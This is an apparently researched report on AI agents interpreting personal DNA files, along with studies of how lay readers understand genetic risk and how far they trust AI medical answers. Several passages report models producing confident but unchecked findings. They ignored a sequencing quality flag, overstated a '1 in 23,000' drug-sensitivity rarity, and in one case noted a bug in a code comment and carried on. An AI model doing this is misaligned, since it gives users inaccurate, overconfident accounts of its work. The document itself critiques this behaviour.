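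It made so much sense that he became suspicious. He asked the models to assess the report bluntly, as a senior scientist would assess a graduate student's work. They found at least one problem with every gene in their own story. Some of the variants were very common, and ClinVar listed several as benign. For some, the evidence of harm came from a single report, and others were in genes with only tiny effects.

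The population frequencies and ClinVar labels were already available, and the models could have checked them before writing their explanation. Instead, they looked for variants that fitted his symptoms and found some.

Bloom then tried a stricter search of all 5 million variants. The models kept only variants that had a frequency below 0.1% and probably had a major effect on a gene. They also removed 29 false results in GBA1, which the software produced because the genome contains a near-identical inactive copy of that gene. This left 27 candidates. Healthy people typically have around 100 variants that disable a copy of a gene, some of them rare, so a list like this is not alarming in itself.

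The most exciting candidate was an error. It was an apparently new variant in SYN2, a gene that researchers have linked to bipolar disorder and to how well lithium works. Sequencing machines read each stretch of DNA many times, and a variant inherited on one of a person's two copies should appear in about half of those reads. The SYN2 variant appeared in only 3 of 37. If Bloom had inherited it, the chance of seeing it in so few reads would be about 1 in 16 million. All three reads also came from the same strand of DNA, which is a weaker warning sign because it would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

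The sequencing software had already marked the result as doubtful, but the models' analysis had not checked the mark. Unlike a chip file, this file contained the information needed to reject the false alarm, and the models overlooked it until they inspected the individual reads.

The models described two of the rare variants as genuine findings. One was a small deletion in LPP, a gene in a region associated with coeliac disease. They wrote that bipolar disorder and coeliac disease share some genetic influences, and called the finding "speculative". That overlap comes from many variants across the population and provides no evidence about this deletion. The other variant disabled one copy of a gene that helps cells take up certain drugs, and its effects are modest at most.

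The models also calculated polygenic scores for seven conditions. Bloom's score for bipolar disorder was raised, but his score for another condition that runs in his family was near zero. He first took this as a sign that his family had an unusual form of the condition. On advice from the physicist Steve Hsu, he then checked the quality of the scores and found that most were too weak for a low result to mean much.

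A commenter also pointed out that Bloom's file listed only his differences from the reference genome. In many scores the risk version is the reference one, so a program that mishandles positions missing from the file gets the score wrong. Bloom later found that one of the models had noted this problem in a code comment and continued anyway.

### Why "1 in 23,000" is not a measure of risk

The part of the project that Bloom valued most concerned drugs. Enzymes in the liver break down many medicines, and variants in the enzyme genes can make them work faster or slower. This is one of the few areas where a common variant can affect a medical decision on its own, and an expert consortium, CPIC, publishes guidelines for doctors. Bloom had less usual results for four of these genes:

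| Gene | Enzyme activity | Share of Europeans with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| CYP2C19 | Much faster than usual | 4.4% |
| CYP2B6 | Slow | 4.2% |
| CYP2D6 | Somewhat reduced | 25% |
| CYP3A4 | Somewhat reduced | 9.5% |

The models multiplied the four shares and got 0.0044%, or about 1 in 23,000. They wrote in their report that most doctors would never have seen this combination and that people with it should expect reactions to many drugs.

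The multiplication is reasonable, because the four genes are on different chromosomes and people inherit them more or less independently. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because almost any combination is rare if it includes enough genes. If 60% of people had the most common result for each of 20 genes, only about 1 person in 27,000 would have the most common result for all 20 (0.6²⁰), even though that would be the most common combination.

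When the models added two more genes to Bloom's profile, their estimate of its frequency fell from 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 129,000, but Bloom had not become more sensitive to any drug. One addition was a CYP3A5 result that 88% of Europeans have. The other was a specific pair of NAT2 variants that 20% have, although about half of Europeans have some pair that makes the enzyme slow.

The models also chose the four genes after seeing the results, because his results in those genes were unusual. Suppose there are 20 drug genes, and 5% of people have an uncommon result in each. The chance of having uncommon results in three genes chosen in advance is 1 in 8,000, but the chance of having them in at least three of the 20 is about 1 in 13. The agent can pick out those genes for anyone who has such results.

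The effects can also go in opposite directions. A fast CYP2C19 enzyme lowers the level of many drugs that it breaks down, while a slow CYP3A4 enzyme raises the level of others. Someone with both could need more of one medicine and less of another, which is different from being sensitive to drugs in general.

To show that the combination is risky, researchers would have to compare people who have it with people who don't. That comparison is harder because the combination is so rare that even a study of 500,000 people would include only about 22 who have it.

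### Predictions that partly succeeded

Bloom had better evidence than the rarity figure. He gave his drug-gene results to fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and asked them to predict his reactions to 88 drugs. The sessions had no information about how he had reacted to any medicine, but he already knew his reactions to 18 of the drugs. By his count, the models were fully right about six or seven of those 18 and partly right about three to five. On two more, one model was right and the other wrong. The models were presumably wrong about the remaining four to seven.

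Some of the correct predictions were specific. The models predicted that he would clear caffeine slowly, and caffeine does disturb his sleep. They also predicted higher levels of the sedating drug quetiapine, which had made him very drowsy, and more side effects from sulfasalazine, which had given him bad headaches. Other correct predictions showed little, such as that lithium would cause no unusual problems. The kidneys remove lithium from the body, so a doctor would have said the same without DNA data.

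The failures included codeine, which both models expected to work poorly but which worked normally. Two of his genes had opposite implications for how he would respond to diazepam. GPT-5.4 called the evidence mixed, while Claude predicted a shorter effect than usual, but he was groggy for 24 to 36 hours.

The models did not know the outcomes, but the test had no control. Bloom reacts strongly to many drugs, so a model that predicted a strong reaction every time would often have been right. He could check for this by giving another fresh session the same list of drugs with someone else's genes. If those predictions were about as accurate, his own genes had added little. Some of the grading was also uncertain. The lurasidone prediction received full marks in the write-up, although Bloom was not sure that his reaction to the drug had been unusual.

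He concluded that the drug results were not due to chance and were the only results that held up when checked. This is plausible for the best-studied genes, but it is one person's account of his own memories.

### Agents that notice a problem and carry on

The ignored quality mark and the comment in the code are examples of a weakness that OpenAI has measured in research tasks. In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) gave AI agents 129 problems in genetics and related fields. Each came with data files, a short description and a quantity to estimate, but no instructions for the analysis. The data contained flaws that would lead a careless analyst to a wrong answer. Li and Ho simulated all the data, so they knew the correct answers. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026).

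| Model, at its best setting | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% |

These are averages over repeated attempts, and the margin of error for the top score runs from 24% to 39%. Grading was all or nothing, so an agent could make most choices correctly and still score low. A typical problem had six points at which a plausible wrong choice would spoil the answer. If those choices were equally hard and independent, an agent that made the right choice 82% of the time would solve only about 30% of problems.

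Running the analysis again would often not have helped, since GPT-5.6 Sol Pro failed all five attempts at 56% of the 129 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with more thinking time, solving 3.7% of problems with its reasoning turned off and 28.7% at the maximum setting. Someone who uses a chatbot's quickest mode may therefore get much worse results than the headline figures.

Li and Ho found that agents often detected a flaw in the data but only made minor corrections when it should have changed the whole analysis. In one problem, agents had to estimate a variant's effect on a protein from six measurements of that protein. GPT-5.5 removed some faulty calibration runs and then averaged all six measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the same runs but also excluded two measurements that disagreed with the rest about the variant's effect. These examples come from selected runs and from the models' descriptions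 of their reasoning. One of the outside reviewers, Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, had a similar impression and told OpenAI that agents "aren't cautious enough about data issues".

The paper's main clinical example is carrier screening for a recessive disease caused by an invented gene, DRX1. A person of African ancestry has tested negative. The agent must estimate the chance that this person is still a carrier, then the chance that a child conceived with a partner from a given group would have the disease. It receives five tables, covering the people screened, the possible partners, control samples, the sites tested and the raw measurements.

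The agent can go wrong at several points:

- Some signals look like a harmful deletion but come from a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere. An agent that counts them reports too many carriers.
- Several markers may belong to a single inherited variant, and the agent has to count them once.
- The test detects the deletion less well in people of African ancestry. An agent that uses the average detection rate for everyone makes a negative result look more reassuring than it is.
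- Only some of the possible partners took the test, and they are not typical of the group.

The correct answers are a 3.96% chance that the person is a carrier and a 0.277% chance (about 1 in 361) of an affected child. The second figure is 3.96% × 28% × ¼, where 28% is the implied share of carriers among the partners and ¼ is the chance that two carriers have an affected child. Nearly all the difficulty lies in working out what the raw measurements mean, since the final multiplication is easy.

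### How far this applies to personal reports

The GeneBench-Pro scores are from June 2026. OpenAI predicted that month that models might solve nearly all the problems by the end of the year, and it has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, so the best current models can probably score higher than 31.5%.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test, does include newer models. It gave agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scores can't be compared with GeneBench-Pro's, because LabBench gives partial credit and runs each task only once, but both tests seem to show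 a similar gap between understanding the evidence and acting on it.

Interpreting one person's DNA file is easier in some ways than these research tasks. The agent rarely has to design a statistical analysis of thousands of people, and it can look up variants in ClinVar, whereas the agents in GeneBench-Pro had no internet access. A simple rule, such as confirming every rare pathogenic result from a chip, would also prevent many false alarms.

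The personal task is harder in other ways. Each GeneBench-Pro problem specifies a quantity to find and has one correct answer that the agent can recover from the data. When someone asks why they are ill, their DNA may not contain the answer, and the agent has to recognise that and stop looking. A request to "find anything interesting" also sets no limit on the number of comparisons.

The scores therefore don't measure the share of personal reports that contain a false alarm. Li and Ho also don't report whether the agents' wrong answers tended to be too high or too low, so the benchmark is evidence that agents mishandle flawed data, but not that they exaggerate risk.

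## How lay readers judge genetic risk claims

The harm from a mistaken risk claim depends partly on the reader. Readers may misread a correct claim, or understand a wrong one and believe it, and the resulting false belief can change how they feel. Researchers have studied all of these problems, but most studies did not involve both language models and genetics. No published study appears to have asked lay people to judge genetic risk claims written by a model.

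### What customers of DNA tests understand

Much of the evidence on lay understanding comes from the Impact of Personal Genomics (PGen) study, which followed new customers of the testing companies 23andMe and Pathway Genomics. They joined online between March and July 2012, after ordering a test. According to *The impact of direct-to-consumer personal genomic testing on perceived risk*, 1,464 eligible people completed a survey before they saw their results. About 71% answered a second survey two weeks after viewing their results, and a similar share answered a third at six months. The researchers could link each person's answers to their test results.

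The second survey included a comprehension test. Ostergren, Gornick and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Customers … Comprehend Genetic Test Results?*, showed 1,030 customers sample reports about invented people, in the format that their own testing company used. On average, the customers answered 79.1% of the 11 questions correctly, but the scores varied a lot from question to question:

| What the customer had to recognise | Correct answers |
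|---|---|
| Erin, a carrier, could pass a variant on to her children | 97.4% |
| Dan's obesity matters for diabetes whatever his genes | 93.1% |
| Frank has a raised risk of muscle damage from a statin | 92.7% |
| Erin probably does not have any of the diseases in her carrier report | 81.1% |
| Lindsay's risk of Alzheimer's disease is much higher than average | 66.0% |
| If both parents carry phenylketonuria, a child has a 25% chance of having it | 63.6% |
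| Dan's genetic risk of diabetes is somewhat lower than average | 59.2% |

Some of the low scores understate how well customers understood the risks. Only "much higher" counted as correct for Lindsay's risk, so a customer who answered "somewhat higher" got no credit. When asked about her actual chance of developing Alzheimer's, which was 43% by age 79 in the 23andMe version, 83.2% of customers chose the right statement. Dan was obese, and many customers probably let that influence their answer about his genes. They were wrong about the genetic result but may have had a sensible idea of his overall risk.

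Only 71% of the customers who saw Erin's report on phenylketonuria, a recessive disease, understood that a carrier most likely does not have the disease. A chatbot that tells readers they "have a pathogenic variant" without explaining what a carrier is could therefore frighten a fair number of them, even in a well-educated group.

About 92% of customers said they were confident they could understand genetic information. But once Ostergren and colleagues accounted for education, number skills and genetic knowledge, people who felt more capable were not significantly more likely to score well on understanding. A chatbot therefore can't tell whether someone has understood a result by asking "Does that make sense?"

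After adjustment for customers' characteristics, the odds of scoring above the median were about 13 times as high at one company as at the other. Since 43% of all customers scored above the median, this implies a gap of roughly 50 percentage points between the companies. Ostergren and colleagues do not say which company did better because they had agreed not to publish comparisons that might give either one a commercial advantage. The design of the reports is an obvious possible cause of the gap, although the two groups of customers may have differed in ways that the survey missed.

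### Percentiles read as probabilities

Polygenic scores are harder to understand, especially when given as percentiles. Driver, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the impact of a new educational tool*, asked 325 US college students to imagine receiving a polygenic score for alcohol use disorder. In a group of 109 students who got no explanation first, 85.3% understood that a score at the 75th percentile meant a higher risk than average. But 77.1% also agreed that they would have "a chance of just over 75%" of developing the disorder.

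In the earlier example of a disease with an average risk of 12%, someone at the 75th percentile has a risk of about 15%. A model could report that percentile correctly and still leave the reader believing the risk is 75%, which is five times too high.

The survey question may have encouraged the error. The students had to agree or disagree with a statement that repeated the number on the graph, and some may have agreed simply because they recognised it. If Driver and colleagues had asked for an estimate in the students' own words, fewer might have answered 75%. Still, the students made the same mistake at every level, including with a below-average score:

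| Score shown | Statement about the student's risk | Agreed, with no explanation | Agreed, after the educational tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile | "Just over 30%" | 73.2% | 63.1% |
| 50th percentile | "Just over 50%" | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| 75th percentile | "Just over 75%" | 77.1% | 66.4% |

The educational tool was a web page that explained polygenic scores and alcohol use disorder with short sentences, colours and animated graphics. Students who saw it averaged 9.67 out of 14 on the whole test, compared with 7.86 for those who got no explanation. A third group read only about alcohol use disorder and averaged 8.38, which was not significantly higher than the no-explanation group's average.

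Most of the improvement came from students who would otherwise have answered "don't know", which counted as incorrect. The average number of "don't know" answers fell from 2.6 to 1.3, while the average number of wrong answers fell only from 3.5 to 3.0. The tool made students more willing to answer, and usually to answer correctly, but did much less to remove their misconceptions. Even after seeing it, 26% agreed that someone with an above-average score would "definitely" develop the disorder.

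The students spent an average of less than two minutes on the page, so a longer explanation might work better. Driver and colleagues suggest giving people their absolute risk, which the tool did not do. The PGen results are consistent with this suggestion, since most customers could identify Lindsay's 43% risk when the report printed it. The two studies tested different people with different questions, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to the format alone.

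People with real polygenic scores also make mistakes. Driver and colleagues cite a study by Peck and colleagues in which 74.4% of people who got their scores from a consumer website answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Those who understood less also reacted more negatively to their scores. The misunderstanding may have caused the distress, but upset people may also have read less carefully.

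### How reassuring the customer studies are

*Consumers of commercial genetic tests understand more than many believe* (Thomas, 2015), a University of Michigan news release on the PGen findings, suggests that customers cope with their results better than critics of consumer testing have often assumed. Ostergren and colleagues cite a study that partly supports this, in which 80% of 199 people who received genetic results for eight conditions by post recalled them accurately.

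The PGen customers were unusual, however, in that about 79% had a college degree and they averaged 4.7 out of 5 on a test of number skills. Leighton and colleagues gave invented results to 145 members of the public, of whom 58% to 72% interpreted them correctly, depending on the scenario. Genetic counsellors did better on average. The public sample was not typical either. Leighton recruited it through Facebook, starting with her own connections, and most respondents were young and highly educated, according to *The Patient in Precision Medicine*. *Internet-Based Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* reports that people understood their results significantly better when a trained health professional delivered them than when they read them online.

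A second limitation, which matters more for language models, is that the customers read fixed reports that a company had designed and revised. US regulators now set a comprehension standard for such reports, whereas a chatbot writes each person a new report whose wording nobody has tested. If comprehension can differ between two professional layouts as much as the PGen results suggest, average comprehension of company reports poorly predicts how well people will understand a chatbot's.

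Researchers in the comprehension studies also assumed that the reports were correct. Someone who reads "HIGH RISK" for type 2 diabetes in Claude's report from the AncestryDNA file and concludes that their risk is high has understood the report. But their belief is false, because the genotype raises the risk only about 6% above average. Understanding a report well doesn't protect readers from this kind of error and may make them more likely to be misled by it.

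Unlike a printed report, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions. A customer who thinks being a carrier means being ill could ask and get a correct explanation within seconds. This may improve comprehension a great deal, but only for people who realise they are confused.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

Readers can't protect themselves from a wrong answer unless they notice that something is wrong with it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 of the questions and asked four physicians to rate the answers. They classed 56% as "high accuracy" and 44% as "low accuracy".

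About 100 people took part in each of three experiments, and each person read ten questions with one answer to each. In the first experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than tossing a coin, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy GPT-3 answers | Low-accuracy GPT-3 answers |
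|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention, out of 5 | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Readers rated the more accurate GPT-3 answers a little higher, but they called 87% of the less accurate ones valid. They also found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors', regardless of accuracy. The doctors' replies were often abrupt forum posts, which probably made GPT-3 look better than it would have next to a doctor speaking to a patient.

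In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. The label did not significantly change how much people trusted the low-accuracy answers. Knowing that a chatbot wrote something may therefore not make readers sceptical enough.

The study is weaker than its title suggests. Its "low accuracy" category included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so many of the answers in it were doubtful rather than false. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In another test, physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers as much less accurate than doctors' answers, while a separate group who did not know the source found no significant difference. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label implies, and the readers who trusted them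 may not have been entirely wrong.

Shekar and colleagues also warn that the bad answers would lead people to seek unnecessary care. Their figures do not establish this, since the differences in the last two rows of the table could be due to chance. The participants were also imagining someone else's problem and had no stake in the answer.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models make far fewer medical errors, but the finding about readers may hold for longer than the finding about the model. Newer models write more fluently, so their remaining mistakes are probably no easier to spot. To spot a mistake in genetics, a reader would often have to know already that a variant is in another gene or that most people have the "risky" genotype, because the wording of the answer wouldn't reveal either.

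### People with chatbots did worse than chatbots alone

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people talk with a model instead of reading a single answer. They worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any source they liked. Each participant had to decide what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital.

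| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used chatbots did no better than those who used their own sources. The models evidently contained the medical knowledge, but the participants' final answers left out most of it.

The researchers inspected 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect details, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information, according to the journal publisher's summary (Nature Asia, 2026). Bean and colleagues add that the chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart. Small changes in a participant's wording, such as whether a headache had started "suddenly", could greatly change the answer.

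Someone with a DNA file would avoid part of this problem, because an agent can read the genotypes without relying on the person's description. But the person still has to mention their age, symptoms and any family illnesses. They also have to work out which findings matter, and a DNA report may mix one important result with dozens of trivial ones. In the trial, people had trouble choosing from a much shorter list.

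Other research suggests that the information a patient provides is crucial. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after someone has turned a patient's vague worry into a clear medical question. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor could reach the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history in 66 cases. It also reports that in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, the chatbot's advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when the case included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms.

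Researchers disagree about how much the format of such tests affects the results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated parts of the ChatGPT Health test and found that the question format changed the models' performance. It does not conclude that natural conversation solves the problem, and it used no human patients. The dispute is therefore about the models' own error rates, not the gap Bean and colleagues found between models and their users.

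The trial used three models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it with human participants and current models. Better medical knowledge alone could not close the gap, because the models already identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Newer models might narrow the gap by asking more questions or giving one clear recommendation.

The closest recent study is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google's health app offered to 5,960 US adults. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that guides people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the agents' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances, and more of the agents' users felt prepared. This suggests that structured questions help, but the study had no group without AI, and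 its survey measured how prepared people felt rather than whether they had reached the right conclusion.

### How people decide whom to believe

Patients say they trust human experts more than chatbots. The National Society of Genetic Counselors (2025) reported two surveys of people who had seen a genetic counsellor. In the larger one, 358 of 383 patients (93.5%) said they could not have got the same information from an AI chatbot, and 90% said the same of an educational video. In the smaller one, 41 of 51 respondents did not think chatbots could replace a counselling appointment, although 16 of the 61 people surveyed had used a chatbot for health questions.

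These opinions are about chatbots in general and do not show whether the patients could recognise a bad answer. The society represents genetic counsellors, and the surveys left out people who use a chatbot because they have no counsellor. Those people have nothing to compare its answers with.

General scepticism also doesn't always lead people to check. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* reports a survey of 115 patients and relatives affected by rare diseases. Of the respondents, 62% were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of AI medical information. Yet 78% had not discussed any such information with a health professional, although some of them may have had none to discuss.

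Customers sometimes judge a DNA report by whether it sounds like them. Bruins, Bührman and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, interviewed 20 Dutch customers. A 41-year-old man thought his results were reliable because he recognised himself in some of them. Another customer spoke to a company specialist, who asked whether he suffered from headaches. He said no, then decided that he did but was too used to them to notice. The specialist attributed the headaches to a missing enzyme.

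Recognising oneself in a report is a weak test of its accuracy because many statements fit many people. If a report made 20 independent claims and each was true of half the population, more than 99% of readers would recognise themselves in at least five. A model's explanation of someone's symptoms has the same weakness, as Bloom found when every group of genes seemed to account for his bipolar disorder.

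Checking a report against visible traits can also make people reject good results. A 70-year-old man in the Dutch study doubted his disease risks because the report gave him an 80% chance of having little or no back hair, and he had a lot. Even when an 80% estimate is accurate, the predicted trait will be absent in one person in five, and a wrong prediction about hair is little evidence that the disease results are poor.

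In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that lay people judged broad statements without quantities, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", to be more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated the statements even higher than the lay people did. "This variant increases the risk of diabetes" has the same form, so readers may apply it too widely. A customer who asks a second chatbot whether such a claim is sound may also get more reassurance than the claim deserves.

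Patients who see only a simplified medical report have no way to notice what it leaves out or gets wrong, even if it is clearly written. In *AI‐driven simplification of surgical reports in gynecologic oncology*, patients found GPT-4's versions of surgical reports much easier to understand than the originals. Experts agreed that the simplified versions were clear, but found them less accurate and complete on clinical and technical details.

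### What believing a result does

A false result can affect people who never act on it. In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, Turnwald and colleagues (2018) tested participants' DNA and then randomly assigned them to be told they had either a high-risk or a protective genotype. Because the assignment didn't depend on their real genotypes, any consistent difference between the groups had to come from what participants believed.

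In one experiment, 116 people exercised on a treadmill after learning a genetic test result about their capacity for exercise. In the other, 107 people ate a meal after learning a genetic test result about how easily they feel full. The results changed how participants felt and how their bodies responded, in the direction they had been led to expect. The groups in the treadmill experiment differed in their breathing, their endurance and how hard the exercise felt, and those in the meal experiment differed in how full they felt and in their physiological signs of fullness.

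Some effects of being told a genetic result were larger than those of the real genotype, but a single common variant usually has little effect. The experiments measured responses shortly after people heard their results, so they do not show that a false result makes anyone obese or unfit over the following years.

A later experiment, *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses* (Vogel, Barthel and colleagues, 2026), found a narrower effect. The researchers took cheek swabs from 76 healthy young adults and pretended to analyse them. They told one group that their genes made them highly susceptible to stress, another that their susceptibility was low, and a third that they had low susceptibility to stress but a high risk of type 2 diabetes. Everyone then gave a speech in a mock job interview and did mental arithmetic in front of two stern judges.

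People in the "high stress" group were more concerned about their result, averaging 2.8 out of 5, compared with 1.4 in the "low stress" group and 1.9 in the diabetes group. They were also more restless than the "low stress" group just after hearing the result, and more restless than the diabetes group just after the interview. But the false result had no significant effect on their blood pressure, heart rate or cortisol, a stress hormone.

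The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Vogel and colleagues studied a different trait, and their sample was too small to rule out minor physical effects. Their participants also only half believed the result. The "high stress" group averaged 3.0 out of 5 when asked whether they had a high genetic sensitivity to stress. Most people already have a good idea of how they handle stress, so a result on one sheet of paper may not change their minds. They have much less experience by which to judge a claim about an obscure gene.

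Real customers may be easier to persuade than these participants, many of whom were psychology students. In the Dutch interviews, a 72-year-old woman said her DNA had revealed very high stress levels she had not been aware of. No DNA test can measure a person's current stress, but she accepted the claim over her own experience.

Correct results can have similar effects. Vogel and colleagues cite a study of people with a variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Those who knew they had the variant did worse on memory tests and rated their own memory lower than those who did not know. In other experiments, people who received genetic feedback about depression remembered having more symptoms. An agent that asks about symptoms after announcing a genetic risk may therefore collect biased answers and treat them as confirmation. It would get more reliable answers by asking about symptoms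 first.

The person whom Claude wrongly described as likely to be lactose intolerant might start to notice stomach trouble after drinking milk. The false result would then seem true, and the person would have less reason to question the rest of the report. Nobody has tested whether this happens with results from a chatbot.

People's habits seem much harder to change than their feelings. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* pooled six studies, with 1,704 participants in total, and found no effect on physical activity from telling people their genetic risk. The estimate was precise enough that more than a small benefit is unlikely.

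*Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk* reports a trial in which 569 healthy middle-aged adults in the east of England received standard lifestyle advice, either alone or with an estimate of their risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers measured physical activity objectively instead of relying on self-reports. Eight weeks later, participants who had received a genetic estimate were no more active than those who had received only the advice. These results offer little support for defending an exaggerated diabetes warning on the grounds that it will at least get the customer to exercise.

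## False reassurance from negative and low-risk results

Genetic results can also make people believe that their risk is lower than it is. This false reassurance has three main sources:

- The test did not look for the harmful variant that the person has.
- The person reads a low polygenic score as protection from the disease.
- The person stops taking a family history of disease seriously because their own test was negative.

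The result itself may be correct in all three cases. "No variants detected" is true if the laboratory found none of the variants it looked for, even if it looked for very few.

### The chance that remains after a negative test

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of carrying a harmful BRCA variant because of their family history, so 100 of them have one. A test that detects 12% of such variants finds 12 carriers and gives the other 988 people a negative result, even though 88 of them are carriers. A person with a negative result therefore still has an 8.9% chance (88 ÷ 988) of carrying a harmful variant, barely lower than the 10% chance before the test.

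The general formula for this residual risk is:

residual risk = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Here *p* is the pre-test chance of carrying a harmful variant, and *s* is the share of such variants the test detects. The formula assumes no false positives.

| Share of variants detected | Chance of carrying one after a negative test, if it was 10% before | If it was 0.25% before |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.9% | 0.22% |
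| 35% | 6.7% | 0.16% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The last column roughly describes someone with no family history. Almost everyone in this group who tests negative has no harmful variant, but that is also true of almost everyone in the group before testing.

The chance of carrying a variant is also different from the chance of getting cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for 23andMe's BRCA report gives the average woman's risk of breast cancer as 12.9%. Women with a harmful BRCA variant have a 45% to 85% risk by age 70, but only 1 in 300 to 1 in 800 people carry one. A negative result from even a perfect test would therefore lower an average woman's risk by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. A woman who concludes from a negative BRCA result that she is unlikely ever to need a mammogram would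 be wrong even if the test covered more of the two genes.

### What consumer BRCA tests miss

23andMe's BRCA report originally covered only the three common Ashkenazi variants. In an announcement, 23andMe (2023) said that it would add 41 more.

The *Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening* estimated how many carriers the three-variant version would miss, using full sequencing results from 348,692 people with breast or ovarian cancer. Of these, 13,987 had a harmful BRCA variant, but only 1,513 of those carriers (10.8%) had one of the three. Some of the researchers worked for Invitae, which did the sequencing and had a commercial interest in showing the limits of cheaper tests.

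Coverage depends heavily on ancestry. These figures combine that study's estimates for three variants with the FDA's for 44:

| Ancestry | Harmful BRCA variants covered by the three-variant test | Covered by the 44-variant test |
|---|---|---|
| Ashkenazi Jewish | 90% | Over 90% |
| Partly Ashkenazi Jewish | 70% | No separate estimate |
| African American, other European, Hispanic or Latino | Under 10% | About 30–40% |
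| East Asian | Under 10% | About 5–25% |
| South Asian | Under 10% | Up to 35% |

The larger test is an improvement, but it still misses most harmful BRCA variants in people without Ashkenazi ancestry. If it detects 35% of these variants, a negative result lowers a customer's chance of carrying one from 10% to 6.7%.

Published estimates of the share of carriers the three-variant test misses vary because they describe different groups. Horton and colleagues wrote that it would miss around 80% of carriers in the general population. It would have missed 89% of carriers among the cancer patients in the sequencing study, and 45 of 64 carriers (70%) among the study's 7,636 apparently healthy people with no reported family history of cancer. The 70% figure is imprecise because there were so few carriers. The share missed also depends on how many people in the group have Ashkenazi ancestry.

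A model could choose a coverage figure based on a customer's reported ancestry, but customers don't always know it. *Identifying Ashkenazi Jewish BRCA1/2 founder variants* describes about 2,800 people whose consumer tests found at least one of the three variants. About 21% of them did not report Jewish ancestry, although the format of the survey question may have inflated that figure. Most of those who did not report it had some detectable Ashkenazi ancestry in their DNA, often a very small amount.

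Clinical tests can miss variants too. *Multi-gene panel testing for hereditary cancer predisposition* reports three people with harmful BRCA1 variants that earlier tests had missed. Two of those tests covered only variants common in particular ethnic groups. The third fully sequenced both BRCA genes but did not cover large deletions and duplications. An agent that reads a file of small sequence changes will also miss these, even if the file comes from a whole genome.

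Many inherited cancer risks also come from genes other than BRCA1 and BRCA2. The sequencing study tested 77,309 of its cancer patients for variants in a larger set of genes and found harmful variants in breast or ovarian cancer genes in 5,944 of them. Of those 5,944, only 2,721 had one in BRCA1 or BRCA2, and 367 had one of the three founder variants. A negative BRCA result, even from full sequencing, therefore does not rule out an inherited risk of breast cancer.

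### When a relative has the disease

A family history raises *p*, so it makes a limited test less reassuring. Horton and colleagues advise doctors to refer patients whose personal or family history meets the usual criteria, whatever their consumer test found. They illustrate this with Lily, a fictitious patient who had breast cancer in her 40s and whose mother died of ovarian cancer. Lily is delighted when a consumer test finds no BRCA variants, but a full clinical test then finds one in BRCA1. The researchers based their cases partly on real referrals.

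The formula can mislead if a relative's variant is known. Suppose a woman's mother has a harmful BRCA1 variant, so the woman has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If 23andMe's report covers that exact variant, a negative result makes it very unlikely that she has it. If the report doesn't cover it, her chance is still 50%. With an average coverage figure of 35%, the formula would give 39%, which is wrong in both situations. A model needs to prompt the user for the mother's exact variant.

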